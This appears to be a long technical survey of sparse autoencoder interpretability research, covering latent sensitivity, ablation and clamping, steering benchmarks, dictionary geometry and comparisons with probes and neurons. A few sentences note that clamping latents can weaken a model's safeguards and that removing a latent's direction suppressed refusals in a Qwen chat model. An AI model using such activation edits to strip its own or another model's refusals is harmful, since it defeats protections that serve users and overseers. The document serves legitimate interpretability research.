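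The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's firings are unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if most firings are weak. Suppose the latent fires 100 times with a value of 10 and 900 times with a value of 0.5. If all of the strong firings and 180 of the weak ones concern the bridge, then only 28% of the firings concern the bridge, but they account for 75% of the total activation.

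Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about weak firings because the largest values affect the model most. They also observed that setting weak values to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. A commenter on the post argues that weak firings still matter for tracing computations. If a later latent combines the Golden Gate Bridge latent with one for positive sentiment, a researcher who understands only strong firings cannot explain the later latent when both inputs fire weakly.

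The cause of the weak firings is also unclear. A latent's strength might represent the model's confidence, or related landmarks might belong to the same concept. Other possibilities are interference, a flaw in the dictionary, or a slightly wrong description.

### How often latents miss similar text

Sensitivity is harder to test because it requires relevant texts chosen without looking at the latent. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues ran only a basic check, the multilingual Wikipedia test described earlier. The test's sentences name the bridge, so they cannot show whether the latent misses indirect references.

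A low score can also mean that the description is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by not using descriptions. They collect 15 short passages that activate a latent, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate it. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

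Their main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per latent, chance could explain some of the 82, but it is much less likely to explain the 23. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten.

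To check that the new texts resembled the latents' real examples, human raters judged 62 that had failed to activate their latents. The raters, who included a member of the team, did not know which texts were new and which were real examples. They rated 79% of these new texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about 1 million. Absorption is one possible cause, since a specific latent can stop a general one from firing. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with size in all seven types of dictionary they compared, including Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

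These averages exclude latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when the team shortened their examples to about 20 tokens. In the largest dictionaries, this removed 79% of the sample. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare concepts or latents that depend on a long context.

### Predicting effects from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) predicts a latent's effects without running the model on any text. It multiplies the latent's decoder column by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest results are the ones the latent promotes most directly. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, these tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

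The two researchers counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of latents per layer met all three conditions in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

Early latents in Llama were easier to interpret by the tokens they detect. Liu and Deng compared encoder rows with the embeddings of input tokens, and the share of latents they could interpret this way was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. An output-based description alone would therefore miss what many early latents do. The exact shares depend on the chosen cutoffs, but the patterns across layers mostly held with other cutoffs.

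A test of the predictions set 100 semantic latents per layer to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each was compared with a latent that failed the conditions, had a decoder column of similar length, and fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect on the score of its associated token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

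Some latents mainly affect attention. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to predict which latents would strongly change what a token attends to. In each test, the median effect of zeroing these latents on attention was at least 43 times that of zeroing matched latents, measured as a ratio. Such a latent can be important without promoting any recognizable group of tokens. The method covers only direct effects, so it can miss those that pass through several later layers.

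### Ablation, clamping and the reconstruction error

Ablation sets a latent to zero and clamping fixes it at a chosen value. Both change the code from z to z′, and the safest way to apply the change is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, called x in earlier formulas. For a single latent, ablation subtracts its value times its decoder column, and has no effect on tokens where the latent is off. Clamping changes those tokens too.

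The alternative is to replace h with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, which also removes the reconstruction error, e = h − (b + Dz). Suppose h = (3, 1), b = 0, and the only active latent has the value 3 and the column (1, 0) in D. The reconstruction is (3, 0), so the error is (0, 1). Ablating the latent with the formula above gives (0, 1), while the alternative gives (0, 0). If the output depends only on the second coordinate, the latent has no effect on it, but the alternative changes that coordinate from 1 to 0 and so makes the latent appear to matter.

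When no latent is edited (z′ = z), the formula returns the original activation, (3, 1), but the alternative returns (3, 0) and so changes the output. This damage can be large in real models, as it was for GPT-4.

An edited activation can still be unrealistic when the error is kept. The edit may set a latent to a value far higher than any the model produces, or activate two latents that never occur together in real text.

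### What clamping does to the rest of the output

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had chosen the label from text that activates the latent, but the prompt in this experiment does not activate it, so the result is independent evidence that the label predicts the latent's effect. It does not show that the model uses the latent when it writes about the bridge. A more direct test would be to ablate the latent on text about the bridge and see whether the relevant predictions get worse, as the team did with the latents for the Kobe Bryant prompt.

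The clamp also affects answers unrelated to the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of the model with this latent amplified. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Stronger clamping does more general damage and eventually makes the output nonsensical. Clamping some latents can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a test should measure more than the intended effect.

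*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) compares full and partial suppression as ways to remove concepts from a model. With partial suppression, latents gave more precise control than the model's own neurons. The best method adjusts the suppression to how likely an activation is to reflect the concept. It removed the concept effectively and raised perplexity the least.

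A latent may predict a behavior but give little control over it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when Gemma 3 models will get multiple-choice questions wrong. They discarded latents that closely tracked superficial properties, such as the letter of the correct answer or the wording of the prompt. They then set each remaining latent to zero, to its average value or to a higher value.

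Edits to the question or the answer options changed the model's preferences more than edits to randomly chosen active latents did, and corrected more errors. But the answer rarely changed, and the direction of the effect depended on the prompt format and the order of the options. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not a general mechanism that causes errors.

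### Interpretability and steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to control its output, and it often relies on the assumption that easily described latents make good controls. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with 90 autoencoders trained on three language models. The autoencoders covered five architectures and six levels of L0, and each had about 16,000 latents. To steer, they added a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the residual stream.

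A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For example, an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question would be rated 2, 0 and 2, for a score of 0.

The team compared the two rankings of the autoencoders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the autoencoder with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

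The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, but with 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level, this is compatible with no relationship. The interpretability score is based only on where latents fire, so it doesn't directly measure their effects on the output.

Many latents barely steer the model, which could hide a stronger relationship among those that do. The team therefore selected latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method, but τ fell to about zero. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it does not establish whether a clearly described latent steers better than a vague one from the same dictionary.

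### Edits that work through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues objected in 2024 that an edit can change the output through a route the model does not normally use, as discussed under end-to-end training. Such an edit can match the real effect exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with two activations, A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The model ignores the first coordinate, the second is normally zero, and the third accounts for the difference in output.

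Suppose a researcher studies the direction (1, 1, 0). A's component along it is (1, 1, 0), and B's is zero. Copying A's component into B gives (1, 1, 0), with an output of 1, the same as A's. Removing it from A gives (1, −1, 1), with an output of 0, the same as B's. Neither edit changes the third coordinate, which the model uses, yet both seem to show that the direction carries the property to the output.

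Testing the coordinates separately exposes the mistake. Copying only the first or only the second coordinate from A into B leaves the output at 0, while copying the third raises it to 1. Both edits also give the second coordinate a nonzero value, which is another warning sign because this never happens when the model runs normally.

Real models have no such labeled coordinates, but researchers can apply similar controls. They can set a latent to values it takes on real text, and check whether the edit changes later layers in the same way as a natural change in the input. They can also make random edits of the same size to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. This comparison alone does not resolve the objection by Makelov and colleagues, because an edit can have a specific effect that random edits lack, yet produce it through a route the model does not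 normally use.

Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses. If the output is the larger of two latents' values and both are 1, ablating either one leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who ablated one latent at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

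## Structure across a dictionary: co-occurrence, neighbourhoods and composition

Ablating one latent at a time can miss latents that matter only as a group. To find such groups, researchers need a measure of which latents belong together, and they have at least three to choose from. Two latents can have similar decoder columns, usually measured by cosine similarity. They can fire together, on the same tokens or in the same passages. They can also have similar effects on the output. Each relation can hold without the other two, as these invented pairs show, each in its own small model with two-dimensional activations:

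| Latents | Decoder columns | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) | Direction only |
| French text and recipes, in French cookbooks | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Firing only |
| The Eiffel Tower and the French government | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Effect only |

The columns of the day latents have a cosine similarity of 0.84, but the latents fire on different tokens. These latents also have opposite effects if later layers read only the second coordinate. The cookbook latents fire together, but one promotes French words and the other ingredients. The last two latents rarely fire together, but both promote "Paris" if the score for "Paris" is the sum of the coordinates.

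### Measuring whether latents fire together

Frequent latents often fire together by chance. If two unrelated latents each fire in 900 of 1,000 passages, they will fire together in about 810. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of passages where both fire divided by the number where at least one does, is 810/990, or 0.82. Two rare latents that each fire in ten passages, eight of them shared, are clearly related but score only 8/12, or 0.67.

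The phi coefficient corrects for this. If n₁₁ passages activate both latents, n₀₀ neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ only one of them, it is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the four totals),

where the four totals are the numbers of passages with and without each latent. It gives 0 for the frequent pair and 0.80 for the rare pair.

The correction matters because some latents fire far more often than others. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for text-retrieval models, latent frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, with a few latents very common and most rare.

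### Neighbourhoods on a map

Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both used UMAP to map their high-dimensional dictionaries in two dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, and related latents formed neighbourhoods on these maps.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the level of detail around a concept varies with the size of the dictionary. The smallest of the three dictionaries, with 1 million latents, has a latent for tourist attractions that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Another fires on transit infrastructure, including bridges, tunnels, ferries and wormholes. The largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, has one specifically for the Golden Gate Bridge. This fits the splitting described earlier. However, UMAP can produce apparent groups even from random points, so a UMAP plot alone is weak evidence of structure.

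Jake Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the superposition hypothesis cannot explain such neighbourhoods. The simple form of the hypothesis holds that directions overlap only because the space is too small to keep them perpendicular, so it should not matter which ones overlap. Adding a list of correlations between features to the hypothesis would describe the geometry without explaining it, because, as a commenter on Mendel's post points out, the full set of pairwise correlations fixes the whole arrangement except for its rotation.

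### Three scales of geometry

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms and trapezoids, such as the parallelogram that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form. If one direction leads from a country to its capital, the difference between "Switzerland" and "Bern" should be parallel to the difference between "Sweden" and "Stockholm". They clustered the differences between all pairs of decoder columns but found mostly noise.

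To find out why, they examined the model's activations on known word pairs and found that irrelevant properties, such as word length, distorted the shapes. Suppose one coordinate represents the step from country to capital and another represents the number of letters. The difference is then (1, −7) from Switzerland to Bern and (1, 3) from Sweden to Stockholm. These vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.89, but they would be identical without the second coordinate.

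Removing such distractors with linear discriminant analysis made the shapes much clearer. However, this method uses the labels of the word pairs to find the directions that best separate the known relations, so the method itself produces some of the improvement. The result is also about activations, so it does not show that the decoder columns form such shapes.

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 and recorded, across 50,000 documents, which latents fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They then used only these co-occurrences to divide the latents into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and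 one for scientific papers.

Two tests compared these lobes with chance. In the first, the team clustered the latents again by cosine similarity. The new clusters' agreement with the lobes was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. In the second, a classifier predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder column, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Among five measures of co-occurrence, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best.

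These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely co-occurrence and direction correspond. Because the blocks are long, two latents can count as firing together without being active on the same token. The lobes therefore reflect kinds of document more than steps in a computation.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the cloud of decoder columns with a Gaussian cloud that has the same spread in every direction. The variance along the decoder cloud's main axes instead fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.24 at layer 0. The hundredth axis therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12 and 33% at layer 0. The Gaussian is a weak baseline, since almost any grouping of related latents would make the cloud uneven. The team does not explain why the structure forms at any of the three scales.

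### Co-occurrence graphs and modules

A graph can show relations that a two-dimensional map distorts. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds graphs from a textbook, with latents as nodes and links between those that often appear together. A latent counts as present in a sentence if its highest value there exceeds a threshold set for that latent, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. Two latents can therefore have a link at the chapter level but none at the sentence level. The graphs also show "bridge concepts" that connect otherwise separate topics. The method first filters out latents unrelated to the subject, which reduces clutter but doesn't test whether the remaining latents appear together more often than they would by chance.

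*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a graph for each latent. The nodes are tokens that often appear near the latent's strong activations, and the links join tokens that appear close together. In GPT-2 small, comparing these graphs revealed groups of latents for punctuation, scripts and code templates that clustering by decoder direction did not find. The groups were stable across settings and random seeds, which makes them less likely to be an accident of one run, but a method can also produce the same meaningless groups repeatedly.

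None of these graphs shows that a group works as a unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider co-occurrence without adequate controls weak evidence for a mechanism, and suggest intervening on whole groups of latents as a better test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to neurons. It links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the output on the same prompts, so the links reflect estimated effects as well as co-occurrence. It then divides the graph into communities and tests those effects by intervening on the communities on new prompts. It reports thousands of communities for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and numerical operations.

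### Navigating by description

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a map for browsing 36,864 latents from an MLP layer of the small language model SmolLM2. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each latent from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. Another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and latents with similar vectors appear close together on the map.

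The map has several levels. Random walks between neighbouring points identify the most visited points, which become landmarks on a coarser map. Selecting a landmark displays the latents around it. One landmark for symbols expanded into 20 latents, which formed groups for programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators.

Distance on this map measures the similarity of descriptions and does not directly reflect decoder columns, co-occurrence or effects. Errors in the descriptions can therefore create groups. The prompt to GPT5-mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several descriptions mention them as if they were part of the text, so the group of placeholder markers may come partly from the labelling procedure. Marcílio-Jr and Eler illustrate the map with one use case and do not compare it with a map of shuffled descriptions.

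### Circles spread over several latents

Sometimes a group of latents together represents a single multi-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines such a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

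A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a circle with a few latents along its axes, but most points would then need two active latents. Sparsity favours many latents around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring latents have similar dictionary columns, so clustering the columns should group these latents together. Engels and colleagues clustered dictionaries this way, reconstructed activations using one cluster at a time, and looked for shapes in the reconstructions.

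In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The order is unlikely to be due to chance, because seven points can lie around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and twelve points in almost 20 million.

Such clear shapes were rare. The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of the paper's authors reported that only days and months seemed clearly interesting among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. The team mostly looked at two-dimensional views, so it could have missed more complicated shapes.

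Models can use these circles to calculate. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. In its early layers, moving the day's point around the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one for another day. The plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days. GPT-2 also had the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, about as many as it would by guessing, so finding such a shape does not show that a model can use it for a given task.

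These circles also explain why changing one latent can have a surprising effect. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at 51 and Wednesday at 103. Adding an equally strong Wednesday latent to a Monday activation then gives a point at Tuesday's angle, at 1.25 times the normal distance from the centre. Mistral seems to use the angle to determine the day, so the edit would probably produce Tuesday.

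### Capturing a curve or cutting it up

Many other quantities form curves or surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a line for temperature, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving activations along some of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from cold to hot.

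They distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and fires together.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and few fire together.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping regions share the shape redundantly.

The team trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on 500 million tokens. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. A captured circle would need only a few latents, though at least three, because nonnegative codes need that many to cover every direction in a plane. But the reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, so the dictionaries mostly diluted the manifolds across many latents. On the manifold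 of years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, while others represented the decade.

TopK autoencoders can capture shapes in synthetic data. With 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, they did so best at about k = 4, while lower values shattered the shapes and higher values diluted them. A larger dictionary may not help, because *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that autoencoders can keep lowering their loss slightly by dividing a circle among more latents.

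To find the latents that share a manifold, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It gives each latent a term for its overall firing rate and each pair a coupling J for their direct connection. For a single pair,

J = ¼ ln(n₁₁n₀₀ / n₁₀n₀₁),

which is 0 for the frequent latents in the earlier example and 1.9 for the rare ones. With more latents, the model also discounts connections that run through a third latent. Latents that avoid each other get a negative coupling, so the method can link "Monday" and "Tuesday" even if they never fire together. Their Jaccard similarity would be 0, the same as for two rare latents that have nothing to do with each other.

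On nine latents from three known manifolds, Ising couplings and conditional firing rates separated the groups best, while decoder similarity failed to separate them. Engels and colleagues, however, got useful clusters from decoder similarity and none from Jaccard similarity. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and co-occurrence measures, and the first tested only nine latents, so neither result settles which relation works best in general.

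When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously unknown group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such recovery unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

### Composition

A red square could activate one latent for red and one for squares, or a single latent for red squares. Suppose that a model represents two colours, red and blue, and two shapes, square and circle, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a coloured shape by adding its colour direction to its shape direction. Four latents can represent every combination exactly, either with one for each colour and one for each shape, or with one for each coloured shape.

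Sparsity favours one latent for each coloured shape over separate latents for colours and shapes. With decoder columns of length 1, representing a coloured shape then takes an L0 of 1 instead of 2 and an L1 penalty of √2 instead of 2. The dictionary would have no latent for red, although the model represents red with its own direction.

A limited dictionary size, by contrast, favours separate latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones, and each combined latent takes a slot that could represent another feature. With an L0 penalty of λ = 0.1, adding a latent for red squares reduces the loss by 0.1 each time one appears, because one latent fires instead of two. Using that slot for a missing feature of length 1 removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, which reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the feature appears. A combined latent is therefore the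 better use of the slot only if the combination is more than nine times as common as the most common missing feature. When it is, the separate latents for red and for squares tend not to fire on red squares, much as a general latent fails to fire under absorption.

Separate latents also do better when the two features vary in relative strength. If red is present at full strength and square at half strength, the activation is r + 0.5s, where r and s are the directions for red and square. The combined latent leaves a squared error of 0.125, for a total loss of 0.225, while two separate latents leave no error and have a total loss of 0.2.

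Separate latents are also hard to learn when the properties nearly always appear together. Chen and colleagues found that their training method no longer recovers all the features once co-occurrence exceeds a critical level.

A combined latent can be correct. If a model represented a scene by adding up its colours and shapes, a red square with a blue circle would produce the same activation as a blue square with a red circle, and no dictionary could tell the two scenes apart. A model that distinguishes them must represent something beyond the sum, such as which colour belongs to which shape, and a latent for red squares might capture it. Researchers can check this by subtracting the red and square directions from the activation and testing whether what remains affects the model's answers about the scene.

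## Comparison with neurons, probes and other simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so they need to do something that methods needing less compute can't. If a researcher can already name a concept and label examples of it, the alternatives are linear probes and the difference between average activations on examples with and without the concept. If nobody has named the concept, there are no labels to train a probe on, so the alternatives are older decomposition methods and the model's own neurons.

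### Classifying text when the concept is known

The encoder computes a dictionary's code from the activation, so the code can't give a classifier more information than the activation does. But the code could still make learning easier. If one latent already matches the target concept, a few examples may be enough to find it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They encoded the last token's activation at layer 20, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them. They compared this classifier with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic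 regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negative ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

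With many dictionaries to choose from, some would beat the baselines on the test data by luck. The team therefore chose a method as a practitioner might, picking the one with the best AUC on validation data and only then evaluating it on the test data. It ran this procedure with and without the dictionary probes among the options. Including them can lower the test AUC. For example, if a dictionary probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data, while the best baseline scores 0.90 and 0.89, adding the dictionary probe lowers the final result from 0.89 to 0.87.

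With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked a dictionary probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected little benefit with so much data, so it made the tasks harder. It cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. (Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that test the team compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression on the activations.)

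The dictionary probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. This was partly because some latents were irrelevant to the task. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. For a third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the team concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

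Better dictionaries might improve these results. At a given dictionary size, probes worked better with a higher L0, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most public dictionaries are too sparse. But Kantamneni and colleagues had already used the highest L0 available at each of the three dictionary sizes in their main comparison.

According to a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on Gemma latents compared well with baselines that used only the last token's activation. A stronger baseline can shrink such an advantage. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents over all the tokens in a text, their dictionary probes looked better than the baselines, until they let the baselines pool raw activations too. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies examined it. The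 studies may also differ in their data, choice of latents and classifiers.

### Steering toward a known concept

The simplest way to find a steering direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without a property from the average on text with it. The refusal direction discussed earlier was computed this way.

CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, tests how well steering methods control the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, difference-in-means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 in the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They also report that the first result came from layer 20 and the second from layer 25, and that the two procedures differed in which layers were available and how settings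 were selected. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the gap the autoencoder caused. Some loss is likely, though, because steering through the latents leaves out any part of the difference between two languages that falls in the reconstruction error.

The subtitle of AxBench, another steering benchmark listed on Neuronpedia, ends "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". One exception comes from the refusal experiments on a small Qwen chat model, where removing one latent's direction suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Still, the blog Astral Codex Ten says that dictionaries generally failed to outperform simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

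According to the same post, a probe is limited by the examples a researcher thought to collect. A model might represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor along different directions, and a probe trained on only one of these could miss the others.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

The main defence of dictionaries is that they were meant for exploration rather than for winning at classification. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for the view that a reusable vocabulary of latents can support exploration beyond any task defined in advance. A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe, but can look through a dictionary's latents for candidates without choosing one first.

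Sparse autoencoders have been useful in some cases. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Smith and Brinkmann, who used dictionaries to identify misaligned features in a preference model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and Marks and colleagues, who used circuits of latents to find and remove bias in classifiers. The inner-conflict latent that made Claude 3 Sonnet say it could not forget a word is a similar case, since the researchers might not have thought to look for it. But each of these is a single example, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the baselines in the studies they cite vary in rigour.

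Their own experiments are a reason for caution. They used the descriptions of latents to look for misleading correlations and wrong labels in their datasets, which is close to discovery because nobody had listed the faults beforehand. The latents revealed such problems, but simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results.

A more convincing comparison would be to plant several unusual properties in a model, then give one team a sparse autoencoder and another team only simpler tools. Researchers could then compare how many properties each team found, how long it took, and how many false leads it followed. The range of tools to compare is growing, and Neuronpedia now also offers natural language autoencoders.

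### PCA, ICA, clustering and sampled activations

Older methods such as PCA and ICA also work without labels, but they would miss some features if superposition is real. Suppose that the three directions in the plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, 120 degrees apart, occur equally often and one at a time. PCA finds perpendicular directions of high variance, but the variance here is 1/2 in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any of the three. Standard ICA can find directions that are not perpendicular, but only as many as there are dimensions, so it could recover at most two of the three. These limits matter less where few features overlap, which may be why ICA matched the 2023 dictionaries in one of the later layers of Pythia-70M.

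Clustering can find any number of directions. It replaces each activation with the centre of its group, which amounts to a dictionary where only one latent is active at a time and its value is always 1. This works when d₁, d₂ or d₃ occurs alone, but d₁ + d₂ needs its own centre. With 1,000 features, one or two present at a time, clustering needs 500,500 centres to represent the combinations that a dictionary can represent with 1,000 latents.

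A dictionary can also be built without training by using a sample of activations as its columns. This recovers the feature directions only if the sample includes activations with a single feature. For example, if three different columns are drawn at random from the four activations d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₁ + d₂, where each dᵢ is one feature's direction, the chance of drawing the three single-feature activations is one in four. If a language model has a hundred features active on a typical token, nearly every sampled column would be a mixture.

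All of these arguments assume that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. If models do this less than researchers once thought, the simplest alternative is to return to studying individual neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

An MLP layer already has the form of a dictionary. Each neuron has input weights that determine when it fires and output weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream, much like a latent's encoder row and decoder column. Researchers call the input weights keys and the output weights values. Lamsiyah and colleagues list neurons and key-value features (citing Ye and colleagues, 2025) among the alternative units for explaining a computation. They ask that comparisons show what a dictionary adds beyond these units.

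Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made such a comparison for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does", not "do". They ranked units by their estimated effect on verb choice, using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, then tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

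A circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the behaviour that remains when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. Its completeness is the fraction that remains when the units inside the circuit are fixed instead, so lower is better. Suppose the model prefers the right verb by 4 points when intact and by 0 when all units are fixed. If the preference is 3.6 points with only the units outside the circuit fixed and 0.4 with only the units inside it fixed, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

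Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than latents, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, researchers had treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons, but the nonlinearity acts on the values inside the layer, before the final linear map. Using those inner values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from the second choice, the method for estimating each unit's effect. Researchers usually used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around one input and needs only one backward pass.

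With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, which made them as sparse as circuits built from the Llama Scope latents for MLP outputs. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, which circuits of latents often have to include as an extra unit that nobody can interpret.

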